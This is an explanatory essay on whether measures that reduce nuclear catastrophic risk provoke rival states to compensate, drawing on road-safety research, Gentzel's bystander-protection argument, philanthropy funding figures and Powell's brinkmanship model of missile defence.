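# Do Measures That Reduce Catastrophic Risk Provoke Rival States to Respond?

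## How reducing one danger can lead rivals to take more risk

Governments negotiate limits on weapons, build shelters, set up hotlines between capitals and change what their missiles aim at to make war less likely, or less deadly if it comes. In response, a rival may build more weapons to restore a threat that the measure weakened, or may press harder in a dispute because a clash now looks less dangerous. The state that took the measure may grow bolder too. These reactions undo part of the added safety, and in bad cases all of it.

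Most of the writing on this problem concerns nuclear weapons, which nine states possess. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that there were about 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

### Risk as probability times consequence

Analysts use the word "risk" for a hazard, for the likelihood of an event and for its outcome, as the US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) documents. For judging a measure, the useful definition multiplies two numbers:

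risk = probability × consequence

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a war that would kill 100 million people. The expected loss is one million deaths a year. A government then finds a way to halve the death toll to 50 million. If the chance of war stays at 1%, the expected loss falls to 500,000. If the chance rises to 1.5%, the expected loss is 750,000, so half the gain is lost. At 2%, the expected loss is back at one million, and the measure has achieved nothing. At 3%, it is 1.5 million, which is worse than it would have been without the measure.

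A measure that cuts the deaths a war would cause by a fraction *c* lowers expected deaths only if the chance of war rises by a factor of less than 1/(1 − *c*). For a measure that halves the deaths, that factor is 2. For one that cuts them by a tenth, it is about 1.11, so a rise in the chance of war from 1% to 1.12% wipes out the benefit. A smaller rise is enough to cancel the benefit of a modest measure, though such a measure presumably also gives a rival less to react to.

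Making nuclear war less destructive could also make it more likely. In *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible*, an essay in The Latecomer, Matthew Gentzel and Matthew Southey imagine a switch that makes every nuclear weapon a hundred times weaker or a hundred times stronger. Weaker weapons would do less damage but might tempt leaders to use them in a crisis, while stronger ones would be worse for civilization but less likely to go off. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, has the same worry about real arms reductions. Smaller arsenals would limit the worst possible war, but fear of that war may help prevent it. Scouras concludes that for many proposed measures, we often do not know whether the net effect would be good or bad.

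Nobody can simply measure the change in probability, either. Scouras reports that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis between 1 in 3 and 1 in 2, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than 1 in 100. A 2005 survey asked 79 experts how likely a nuclear attack was somewhere in the world within ten years, and their answers ranged from 0 to 100%. With estimates this far apart, nobody could detect that a measure had doubled the yearly chance of war from 1% to 2%. Arguments about how rivals respond therefore rely heavily on incentives and on evidence from smaller conflicts.

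### Arming and bolder conduct

A rival makes a *competitive response* when it builds more or different weapons, or acts more boldly, because of a measure. *Risk compensation* means taking more risk because a danger has become less likely or less harmful. The Latecomer essay uses the term more broadly, for nearly all offsetting reactions, but a state's motives for arming differ from its motives for acting recklessly.

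If a country builds shelters good enough to save half its city dwellers, a rival that wants to threaten the same losses as before can add warheads. The rival may be no more willing to go to war, but if it succeeds, the deaths in a war will rise back towards their old level. Bolder conduct raises the other term of the product, the probability of war. It often takes the form of *brinkmanship*, which means pressuring a rival by raising the shared risk that events get out of control. A state's *resolve* is the greatest risk of disaster it will accept to prevail in a crisis.

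Either side may become bolder. The leaders of a country with shelters have less to lose, so they may push harder in the next confrontation. The rival is more likely to be the one that takes more risk when a measure weakens the threat against it. The Latecomer gives the example of a government that withdraws troops from an enemy's border to reduce the risk of war and thereby invites an invasion. Greater boldness is harder to measure than an arms buildup, because observers can count new missiles, at least roughly, but can only guess whether a leader would have backed down without the shelters.

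### Deterrence and the forces behind it

*Deterrence* means preventing an action by making an opponent expect to lose more than it would gain. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces an attacker that its attack would fail, for example because air defences would shoot down its bombers, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation. India threatens conventional strikes to deter attacks by militants based in Pakistan. Pakistan tries to deter those strikes with its conventional forces and the possibility that it would use nuclear weapons.

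The threat of nuclear retaliation works only if some weapons would survive an enemy's first strike and could be fired back. Such weapons are called a *second-strike force*, and missile submarines hidden at sea are the usual example. Scouras argues that what matters is the number of warheads that would reach their targets, which is far smaller than the arsenal because some warheads are in storage and others would be destroyed in the attack, malfunction or be stopped by defences. How many must arrive has long been disputed. In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, set the standard at the ability to destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

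*Counterforce* means aiming at the enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. One purpose is *damage limitation*, which means reducing the harm one's own country would suffer in a nuclear war by attacking enemy weapons or defending against them. Global Security Review describes this as a capability for prevailing in a nuclear war if one occurs. The clearest case is a strike on missile silos before the missiles are launched. Such a strike could save millions of the attacker's citizens, but the prospect of one also gives the other side a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses its weapons. Strategists call this "use it or lose it" pressure.

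That is one instance of the *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Missile defence is the standard example. After the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, Russia, China and North Korea built new nuclear systems to defeat them, according to an article from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The dilemma can arise even when neither side has aggressive intentions, because neither can be sure of the other's.

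### The stability-instability paradox

If nuclear stalemate makes all-out war unthinkable, smaller conflicts may become safer to start. Strategists call this the *stability-instability paradox*. The French Ministry of Defence (2013) traces the idea to the military historian Basil Liddell Hart, who wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made limited war more likely to the extent that it made total war less likely. The political scientist Glenn Snyder developed it into a theory in 1965.

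The argument was first applied to Europe, as Kapur (2005) explains in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*. Once both superpowers could destroy each other, it was hard to believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over France or West Germany. The Soviet Union, with the stronger army, might then invade without much fear of nuclear retaliation. To deter an invasion, the United States deliberately made escalation more likely if one occurred, by stationing troops and short-range nuclear weapons in Europe as a trip wire.

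Most scholars use the stability-instability paradox to explain the fighting between India and Pakistan, above all the 1999 border war at Kargil, in Kashmir. Kapur makes a good objection. If nuclear escalation had really been improbable, Pakistan's bombs would have given it little protection as the weaker side, and India would have had every reason to hit back hard across the border. Instead, Pakistan acted boldly and India held back. Kapur argues that the nuclear danger was real enough to restrain India and bring in foreign mediators, so danger rather than safety encouraged the attack. India has since become less restrained. In May 2025 it struck nine sites in Pakistan after a terrorist attack, and the two sides exchanged missiles and drones. The Stimson Center reads this as a sign that the paradox still applies. But Kapur's argument complicates any simple theory of compensation, because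 a state that benefits from a shared danger may become more cautious when the danger shrinks.

Statistical tests have not settled the matter. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that war is much less likely when both states in a pair have nuclear weapons, but the results also suggest that such pairs take more risks in lesser disputes. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used methods they considered more suitable and found no significant difference in either war or lesser disputes. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars, an implausibly large figure. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict, which was missing from earlier datasets, and found significantly more of it between nuclear-armed states.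 The evidence for more risk-taking is therefore stronger for indirect conflict than for direct clashes. Even for indirect conflict, it is hard to tell how much the weapons themselves contributed, because nuclear pairs are few and include some of the world's most hostile rivals.

### What car safety shows about compensation

There is far more data on driving than on war. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other safety features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, reported evidence consistent with drivers taking more risk after the rules took effect. The reasoning is that a driver who expects to survive a crash unhurt has less reason to avoid one.

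In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, a much later interview, Peltzman said he had found that accidents became more frequent but less harmful, with no net change in driver deaths. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, instead described Peltzman as claiming that additional deaths outside cars cancelled out the lives saved inside them.

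Researchers can test whether seat belts make drivers careless by looking at deaths outside the car. A seat belt cannot protect a pedestrian or a cyclist, so if belted drivers become careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, looked for this effect in all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison of belt use and deaths makes belts look harmful, a problem that had misled earlier researchers. Cohen and Einav avoided it by using changes in belt use that followed from new seat-belt laws. They found that belt use clearly reduced deaths among people in cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among everyone else.

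Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among car occupants, again with little sign of harm to others. However, when Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, most versions of the analysis showed more deaths among people outside cars where a state had tightened an existing law.

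Other studies fill in the range between no compensation and full compensation:

- **Little or none.** Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offset.
- **Partial.** Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the engineering gains appeared to swamp it.
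- **Complete.** In Formula One racing between 1963 and 1973, cars became safer and drivers more reckless, and *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* puts the average effect on driver casualties at zero.

The literature as a whole supports the "no offset" view less than the seat-belt studies alone do. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* reports that most earlier tests of car safety policies found some offsetting behaviour, but those tests used aggregate data, which makes individual choices hard to isolate. Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work", but he still defends the theory and says that critics dispute only the size of the response.

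Rival states seem more like racing drivers than commuters. Driving faster saves a commuter a few minutes, but it can win a racing driver the race, and each state can similarly turn a margin of safety into an advantage over the other. This is only an analogy, and it covers only part of the problem. Road studies measure how protected people behave, but a rival state can also respond to another state's protection by arming itself.

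### Whose harm a measure changes

Whether anyone has a reason to respond depends partly on who benefits. Measures that reduce the harm of war can protect four groups.

Shelters and missile defences protect a state's own people. That state's leaders may then accept more risk, and a rival whose threat is now weaker may build more weapons to strengthen it again.

More accurate weapons with smaller warheads could reduce deaths among the rival's people. But the rival's leaders may feel freer to act if they expect fewer losses, and the attacker may find it easier to order a strike.

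A bunker protects a country's leaders, which removes a personal reason for them to be cautious. *Tailored deterrence* instead threatens the particular things an adversary's leaders value, such as their hold on power. Threatening leaders directly can bring back the pressure to fire first.

The last group is *bystanders*, people whom the deciding leaders do not count, mainly in countries outside the war. Leaders ignore them to varying degrees. A leader's *weight on foreign lives* runs from 0, where a foreign death counts for nothing, to 1, where it counts as much as a death at home. Gentzel has argued that protecting bystanders need not provoke a response, because it barely changes the calculation of a leader whose weight is near 0. In practice the groups overlap. *Nuclear winter*, the cooling and crop failure that soot from burning cities could cause, would starve people in both neutral and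 warring countries. Scouras reports that the US Defense Department leaves nuclear winter out of its war planning, yet has argued that the prospect of it helps deterrence by making nuclear war more horrific. Food stored in a neutral country for its own population would come much closer to helping only bystanders.

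## The argument that protecting people leaders disregard provokes no response

Matthew Gentzel's claim that protecting bystanders need not provoke a response rests on an account of when anyone responds to a safety measure at all. Gentzel (2023), in *Countering Competitive Risk Compensation*, an article for CSIS, draws on research into safety rules to find conditions under which compensation is weak or absent. Leaders cannot react to a change they do not know about. They have little reason to react if it affects nobody they care about. And some people have no means of reacting, whatever they would like to do. As a series of steps, the argument runs like this:

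1. Leaders respond to a measure only if they notice it, value what it changes and have some way of acting on it.
2. A war would harm many people whom the leaders deciding on it do not value, above all in countries outside the war.
3. A measure that reduces only the harm to those people leaves the leaders with the same reasons for caution, and the same reasons for building weapons, as before.
4. Such a measure therefore provokes no competitive response and keeps its full benefit.

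The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Gentzel writes more cautiously that such measures "can provide the opportunity for risk reduction without triggering a competitive response". Most of the difficulty is in finding a measure that helps *only* people whom leaders disregard, and then finding someone to pay for it.

The conditions in the first step closely match a checklist from road safety. In a 2000 lecture, the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund proposed four questions for predicting when people will compensate. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research centre, summarises them as asking whether road users notice the measure, are affected by it, have a motive to change their behaviour, and are free to change it.

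The same review reports Elvik's hypothesis that drivers adapt more to measures that prevent accidents than to measures that make injuries less severe, and several studies in the review support it. Antilock brakes affect a car's everyday handling, while an airbag gives a driver no feedback until a crash. If states behaved the same way, storing food for survivors would provoke less of a response than making war less likely.

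Seat belts are hard to reconcile with that hypothesis, because they too work by reducing injuries. After Great Britain introduced its seat-belt law in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They did not attribute all of this increase to careless driving. The first step is also harder for governments to avoid than for drivers, because governments employ intelligence services to notice what their rivals are doing.

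### Protecting bystanders and sparing civilians

Gentzel applies this reasoning to two different policies. One is to protect bystanders, for example by storing food in a neutral country. This reduces the externalities of war, meaning the harm to people who have no part in the decision to fight, without requiring anyone to change their weapons or war plans.

The other policy, which Gentzel and Matthew Southey develop in The Latecomer, is tailored deterrence combined with an effort to spare everyone except the leaders. A precise conventional weapon could destroy a particular building or vehicle where an older plan would have used a nuclear weapon on a city. Gentzel suggests that such weapons might one day sustain deterrence while causing hundreds to thousands of times less destruction than the alternative war plans.

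Protecting bystanders works if leaders care little about foreign lives, whereas sparing an enemy's civilians works if the enemy's leaders care much more about their own power than about their own people. Gentzel and Southey have dictators in mind, and that may be a fair assumption for some dictators. But if a leader does care about the country's cities, a promise to spare them weakens deterrence. An elected leader's hold on power also depends on the people in those cities, so it is harder to threaten that power without threatening the people.

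Tailored deterrence also changes weapons and targets, which rivals watch closely. Their leaders will certainly notice the policy, and it directly concerns things they value. The claim that nobody will respond is therefore much weaker for tailored deterrence than for grain in a neutral country.

### Secrecy, blind spots and lack of means

Secrecy, like indifference, might keep a rival from responding. A government could prepare a secret plan for stopping a limited nuclear war from growing, and an enemy that did not know the plan could not exploit it. Gentzel and Southey argue that an enemy could do little even if it suspected that such a plan existed. They also suggest that AI could help countries hide their nuclear weapons so well that they would need fewer of them, although a country that feared a rival might defeat its algorithm could still feel pressure to build more. But Gentzel acknowledges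 that knowing the other side keeps secrets is itself frightening.

A rival may also miss a measure in plain view because its intelligence agencies are focused on something else. Even if they notice it, the bureaucracy can be slow to react, and the risk is lower in the meantime. Gentzel adds that some leaders deliberately avoid learning how their actions affect people they do not care about.

Lack of means is a less promising reason to expect no response, because heads of state nearly always have some way to take more risk if they want to. It is a better reason within a country, where secure command systems can stop a rogue officer from using a nuclear weapon.

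Secrecy and blind spots prevent a response only until the rival finds out about the measure. Protecting people the rival disregards would, at least in principle, provoke no response even if the government announced the whole programme and published the location of every grain store.

### States that trade nuclear risk for other goals

The problem is harder when leaders do care about the harm that a measure reduces. In *Modelling risk responses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a state weighs the expected harm of nuclear war against what it could gain by risking one. The Soviet Union wanted West Berlin but judged the danger of war too high. Anything that made such a war less likely or less deadly would have reduced the expected harm of trying to take the city.

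The post concludes that if nuclear war could come about only through deliberate risk-taking, measures to reduce the risk would always increase it. That is too strong, because a state may take somewhat more risk than before and still leave the total lower. The model supports a weaker claim, which the post also makes, that a state will usually give up some added safety in exchange for other goals.

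The model leaves out some ways a war can start without a government's decision. A warning system can fail, or soldiers can act on their own, as Soviet troops did in 1962 when they shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without orders from Moscow. Smaller weapons would reduce the harm from such wars, whatever losses leaders would accept over Berlin. But governments partly choose the risk of accidental war, because a nuclear force that is sure to retaliate against a real attack is also more likely to launch on a false alarm.

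The post also advises people outside government to help states get better results from their own efforts to reduce risk. A government has more reason to invest in diplomacy if diplomacy becomes more effective, but less reason to provide safety itself if an outside group supplies it directly, for example by building fallout shelters. The post therefore favors having better people work on nuclear risk inside governments over building shelters privately. It acknowledges that this advice could backfire, because better diplomacy can also make a provocation less dangerous and so more tempting.

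The concern that outside efforts will replace a government's own is smaller when those efforts protect bystanders. A nuclear-armed state that spends almost nothing on protecting foreigners has almost nothing to cut when someone else starts protecting them.

*Modelling risk responses* also casts doubt on whether leaders respond to the number of deaths. Kennedy's advisers McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara both believed that the chance of even one nuclear weapon hitting the United States was close to an absolute deterrent. People also find it hard to feel the difference between very large numbers of deaths. If leaders are this cautious, cutting the expected toll from 100 million to 50 million would hardly make them bolder. Gentzel's restriction to people whom leaders disregard would then be stricter than necessary.

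The post is more confident that leaders respond to the *probability* of war, and its main example is the Berlin crisis of 1961. The Soviet Union backed down after the United States stood firm and revealed that it knew it was well ahead in nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about whether the cause was American superiority, American resolve, or Khrushchev's suspicion that Kennedy was not in control of the government. Any of these could have made Soviet leaders think war was more likely if they pressed on. But American superiority could also have made them expect a worse war, so the crisis is not clear evidence that they responded to the probability of war rather than its severity.

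Even if this doubt about death tolls is right, it applies only to how boldly leaders act. Military planners may still count how many people an arsenal could kill. McNamara thought one bomb was nearly enough to deter, yet he judged the American arsenal by the share of the Soviet population it could destroy. A planner using that standard would add warheads if the Soviet Union built good shelters, but not in response to food for people in a neutral country.

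How much this matters depends on how close a state already is to acting. The post's example is an American decision to defend Taiwan. If the United States would almost never fight China while China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, then making an accidental war less deadly would be very valuable and would embolden nobody. If the American decision is sensitive to the chance of nuclear war, under the model it is better to concentrate on accidents. The post doesn't settle which is true, and it warns against relying on a single model of states as rational actors. Such a model fits military budgets particularly poorly, because the armed services tend to compete for money using whatever arguments will help them.

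### Leaders who care indirectly

Few leaders are likely to give foreign lives a weight of exactly zero. Fortunately, the argument does not need that. Suppose a war would kill 100 million people, 60 million of them bystanders, and a measure would save 50 million of those bystanders. A leader who counts a bystander's death as a tenth of any other sees the toll fall from 46 million to 41 million. If that leader then accepted more risk until the expected loss, by the leader's own count, was back where it started, the chance of war would rise from 1% to about 1.12%. True expected deaths would still fall from one million a year to about 560,000. With a weight of one half they would fall to about 780,000. Only a leader who counted bystanders fully would cancel the whole gain. (The formal models of crises treat this more carefully.)

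The weight leaders give to harm abroad reflects every reason they have to care about it, and compassion may be the smallest. Allies are foreigners too, and losing them would harm the leader's own country, which fallout from abroad could also reach. A government that starved half the world might find few others willing to trade with it. Gentzel himself argues that needless economic damage and international pressure can deter even leaders who care nothing for foreign civilians.

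The economic links may be stronger than governments have assumed. *Global Nuclear Effects* (2025), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, argues that the economic damage from nuclear use would probably be far more extensive than earlier estimates suggested, because economies now depend heavily on trade and shared financial markets. In NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (October 2026), Nick Ritchie argues that even a "limited" exchange could raise food prices and cause water and power systems to fail far from any explosion.

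This weakens the argument only where a protective measure also reduces the harm to the leaders' own country. Grain that keeps people alive in a poor neutral country probably does little to protect banks in Moscow or Washington. A plan to keep world trade and finance running after a nuclear war would protect them much more, so it is more likely to provoke a response, though it might also save more people.

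So far, governments do not seem to have paid much attention to any of these harms. *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023) concludes that the consequences of nuclear use have been "only incidental" to nuclear policy in the four decades since scientists first warned of nuclear winter. This appears to support Gentzel's case. Some leaders may be equally dismissive of foreigners. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment quotes Vladimir Putin asking in 2018 what use the world would be without Russia in it. But Putin was talking about retaliation for an attack that would destroy Russia, so the remark is weak evidence of how he would weigh foreign deaths before starting a war.

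Leaders may not always disregard famine abroad. In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is carrying out the first UN study of the global effects in decades, according to NTI. People who support such studies often hope that leaders will become more cautious once they understand the consequences. If that works, the prospect of famine abroad will help deter leaders, and relieving it later could remove some of their caution. Campaigners may therefore find it hard to make leaders fear the global effects of war without also making them react when someone reduces those effects. This conflict arises only if leaders come to value bystanders or fear consequences for themselves, and learning that a war would starve strangers does not by itself make leaders care.

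### Threats that leaders might carry out

Tailored deterrence faces a further problem, because a less destructive threat is easier to believe. An enemy has more reason to believe a president's threat to destroy one command post than a threat to kill ten million people over a small piece of territory. Gentzel counts this as an advantage, because believable threats are more likely to deter.

Leaders' restraint makes a large threat hard to believe, but it also makes them reluctant to carry it out. They may attack sooner if they expect to kill fewer unintended victims. Gentzel recognises this, and warns that war could become more likely if countries also came to see one another as readier to strike first. Very accurate weapons can make that fear reasonable, because they add to "use it or lose it" pressure. The Latecomer discusses targeting only conventional forces and the industry that supports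 them, instead of leaders and nuclear forces. This would reduce the pressure to fire early, but attacks on industry would still harm civilians on a massive scale, and leaders could continue a limited nuclear war without being directly threatened.

Gentzel replies that countries could keep roughly the present balance with much less harm to people if all sides still had second-strike forces. That seems plausible as an end point, but the transition is dangerous because one side may acquire precise weapons before the other has learned to protect its forces against them. Gentzel acknowledges this danger and calls for great caution during the transition.

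### How a rival may read the measure

Good intentions are hard to prove to a rival. A government that stores food for its own population may say it is preparing for any disaster, while its enemy sees preparations for war. Gentzel argues that a rival that suspects a hidden competitive motive can react in ways that defeat a measure's purpose, and gives the example of the treaty banning biological weapons. The United States pushed for the ban, and the Soviet Union responded by speeding up its own biological weapons work. Chinese officials have opposed some risk-reduction measures because they think these guardrails would make provocative behaviour safer for the other side.

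Obvious eagerness to reduce risk can also cause trouble, because a rival may hold out for concessions. Gentzel proposes giving more of the work to independent institutions, which rivals may find easier to trust if their funding and affiliations do not suggest bias. This approach suits bystander protection well. A grain reserve that Brazil bought for Brazilians would give the United States no obvious military advantage. A rival would have more reason for suspicion if the US Air Force delivered the grain.

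### Who would pay

Leaders who give no weight to foreign lives will not object to someone else's grain reserve for foreigners, but they will not pay for one either. Nuclear-armed states have the most money and military information, yet if the argument's premise is true, they have no reason to use either to protect bystanders.

They do have reasons to buy precise weapons, which are useful in war, so they may adopt tailored deterrence without any persuasion. But they would do so for competitive motives, which give rivals cause to respond. Protecting bystanders gives rivals little cause to respond, but none of the powers that create the danger is an obvious sponsor.

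Gentzel's answer is private philanthropy, which can protect people regardless of where they live and can look for cheap opportunities that other institutions have no incentive to find. Gentzel co-leads the nuclear weapons policy programme at Longview Philanthropy and so has a professional interest in that answer, but the reasoning is sound regardless. However, little money is available. *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors from Founders Pledge, puts philanthropic spending on all nuclear issues at about $30 million a year now that the MacArthur Foundation, formerly a major funder, has withdrawn.

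Very little of this money goes to reducing the damage once a war has begun. Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom*, which Gentzel reviewed before publication, estimates the share at no more than one-thirtieth, or about $1 million if the total is $30 million a year. The category is also much wider than bystander protection, since it includes ways to stop a nuclear war from escalating. The grants closest to Gentzel's idea have mostly paid for research. Rutgers University received about $8 million between 2017 and 2020 to study the effects of nuclear war, and Penn State about $3.2 million for work on producing food after a global catastrophe. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after such disasters, received about $1.3 million between 2017 and 2022.

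The neglect is partly political. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Founders Pledge that people on the left do not want to admit that a nuclear war might be controllable, because this could justify new weapons, while people on the right fear looking like Dr Strangelove. Some funders also worry that preparing for the aftermath would make war seem survivable and so more likely. Founders Pledge replies that accidents happen whatever leaders believe, and that civil defence might make an attacker less certain of what its weapons would achieve, but it accepts that the worry is valid and needs research. The worry applies much less to protecting people in neutral countries, since food there would not help those who start a war to survive it.

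The exposed countries have the clearest motive to act, and some people in countries without nuclear weapons have begun to study the problem. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) collects papers that followed a June 2026 workshop in Stockholm, where scientists, lawyers and policymakers discussed the effects, especially on the Nordic region. Wealthy countries could afford substantial food reserves if they decided the danger justified them. Poorer countries, which may have the most people at risk, would find it much harder to set grain aside for a war that may never come.

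Donors could not feed those countries on $30 million a year, but they could help the governments there work out which preparations would save the most lives per dollar. The advice in *Modelling risk responses* makes sense here, because a donated reserve might replace one that a government would have bought anyway, while a cheaper way of preparing gives the government a reason to do more.

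## Models of nuclear crises: how much risk a leader will run

Two countries that can each retaliate after any attack should find it hard to threaten one another credibly, because carrying out a nuclear threat would be suicidal. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union pressed each other hard over Berlin and Cuba, despite the risk of nuclear war. Models of how they did this also give an idea of what leaders would do if war became a little less dangerous.

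### Threats that leave something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that instead of threatening to start a nuclear war, a state can threaten to continue with something less drastic, such as a blockade or a limited battle, that might lead to nuclear war by accident. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance." History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* recounts his comparison to two climbers who share a rope near the edge of a cliff. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but either can step closer to the edge, where one slip would kill both. The climber who minds the danger more will give way first.

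Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, modeled this idea mathematically. Powell stresses that leaders who engage in brinkmanship need not be reckless and may hate raising the risk but do it anyway because backing down seems worse. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of the Cuban missile crisis, which found that senior American officials thought war could come without either side deciding on it. They accepted some of that risk and deliberately used it to limit what the Soviet Union could do. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, model the same crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time.

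### The most risk a state will accept

In Powell's model, a state in a crisis can back down or hold on. Three numbers describe what is at stake for it:

- *w* is the value of prevailing.
- *s* is the cost of submitting.
- *d* is the cost of disaster, if events get out of control and end in a nuclear attack.

Suppose the state somehow knew that its rival would give way once the risk of disaster reached *r*. By holding on, it would gain *w* with probability 1 − *r* and lose *d* with probability *r*. By backing down, it would lose *s* for certain. Holding on is worthwhile as long as

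(1 − *r*)*w* − *rd* ≥ −*s*

The largest risk that satisfies this condition is the state's resolve:

*R* = (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*)

A state will run more risk if it has more to gain by winning or more to lose by giving in. Powell therefore expects a small nuclear state to be able to deter the much stronger United States from overthrowing its government. The small state's leaders would lose everything by submitting, while the United States could tolerate leaving them in power.

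Risk compensation also follows from the formula, because anything that makes disaster seem less bad to the leader lowers *d* and raises *R*.

*R* is the most risk a state will run, though, and the risk it actually runs is usually much lower. In a crisis, neither side knows when the other will quit. Both hold on while the danger grows, until one gives way or events get out of control. Powell compares this to an auction in which the higher bidder wins but both bidders pay the lower bid. In a crisis, the bids are amounts of risk. If everyone knows which side is more resolute, the less resolute side has no reason to bid, since it would run a risk and lose anyway, so crises happen only when each side thinks it might be the more resolute one.

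In Powell's basic example, each side thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% would accept a 10% risk if that guaranteed victory, but it runs a risk of only about 1.5%. Holding on a little longer is certain to add risk and only somewhat improves its chances of winning.

### Why a partial missile defence can bring more strikes

Powell applies the model to a missile defence that reduces the expected damage from an attack by a fraction *e*, which runs from 0 for a useless system to 1 for a perfect one. The cost of disaster falls from *d* to (1 − *e*)*d*, and the defended state behaves as if its resolve were

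*R* = (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + (1 − *e*)*d*)

Some made-up numbers (not Powell's) show how strong the effect can be. Let *w* = 5, *s* = 5 and *d* = 95, in any unit of harm. The state's resolve is 10/100, or 10%. A defence that is 50% effective cuts *d* to 47.5 and raises resolve to 10/52.5, or about 19%. If the state runs the most risk it will accept, its expected harm is 9.5 without the defence (10% of 95) and about 9.0 with it (19% of 47.5). The defence halves the damage from an attack but makes a state that goes to its limit hardly any safer.

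The same pattern holds with other numbers. At the highest risk a leader will run, expected harm is *R* × *d*, which never exceeds *w* + *s* and comes close to it when disaster is far worse than the prize is good. A state that values winning a dispute at 10 units of harm will accept up to about 10 units of expected harm to win it, whether from a small chance of a terrible war or a larger chance of a less terrible one.

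The outcome short of the limit also depends on the rival. A defence makes the United States more likely to intervene in a dispute and willing to hold out longer. The rival expects this, so it gives way more often. In Powell's main case, the United States thinks the rival is very determined (it is 90% confident that the rival's resolve is at least 10%). Without a defence, the United States would mostly stay out or give up early, so there would be little danger. A fairly good defence makes the contest more even, which gives both sides some reason to hold on, and more crises get out of control.

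The chance that a nuclear weapon hits the United States is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance that the defence fails. In Powell's main case, the chance of a hit keeps rising as the defence improves, and falls only once the defence is very good. The chance of an attack drops below its original level only if the defence is virtually flawless. Powell reports that the American system was supposed to be 95% effective against a small attack. William Perry, a former defence secretary, expected 80 to 90% on the test range and much less in actual use.

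In Powell's model, the United States knows exactly how good its missile defence is and presses harder because of it. It chooses to take part of the benefit as influence abroad and accepts a greater chance of being hit, but it is better off on balance because it wins more disputes. The result therefore doesn't depend on leaders overestimating how well the defence works, as other critics of missile defence worried they would.

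The result does depend on how determined the rival looks to begin with. Powell's equations for a simpler game, in which both states are already in a crisis, make it possible to work out other cases:

| Rival's apparent resolve | Chance of attack, no defence | Chance of attack, 50% defence | Chance of a strike getting through, 50% defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About equal to the defended state's | 4.2% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
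| Much higher (Powell's main case) | 0.9% | 2.9% | 1.5% |

These are averages over all the levels of resolve the two sides might have. Against an equally determined rival, the defence makes an attack slightly more likely but cuts the chance of a strike from 4.2% to 2.4%. Against the very determined rival, the chance of a strike rises from 0.9% to 1.5%. So protecting one's own country does not always backfire, even in a model built around risk compensation. It backfires when it encourages a state to enter contests it would otherwise have avoided.

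### Harm to people outside the war

Powell's *d* includes only the harm that the leader counts. To bring in bystanders, split it into harm at home and harm abroad:

*d* = 95 + weight × *F*

Here *F* is the harm to people in other countries, and the weight is how much the leader values foreign lives. Suppose *F* is 1,000, about ten times the harm at home, and food reserves in neutral countries cut it to 500. The other numbers are unchanged. The table, again with invented values, shows the highest risk the leader would accept and the expected foreign harm at that risk.

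| Weight on foreign lives | *R* before | *R* after | Expected foreign harm before | Expected foreign harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 100 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 9.5% | 91 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 6.7% | 50 | 33 |
| 1 | 0.91% | 1.67% | 9.1 | 8.3 |

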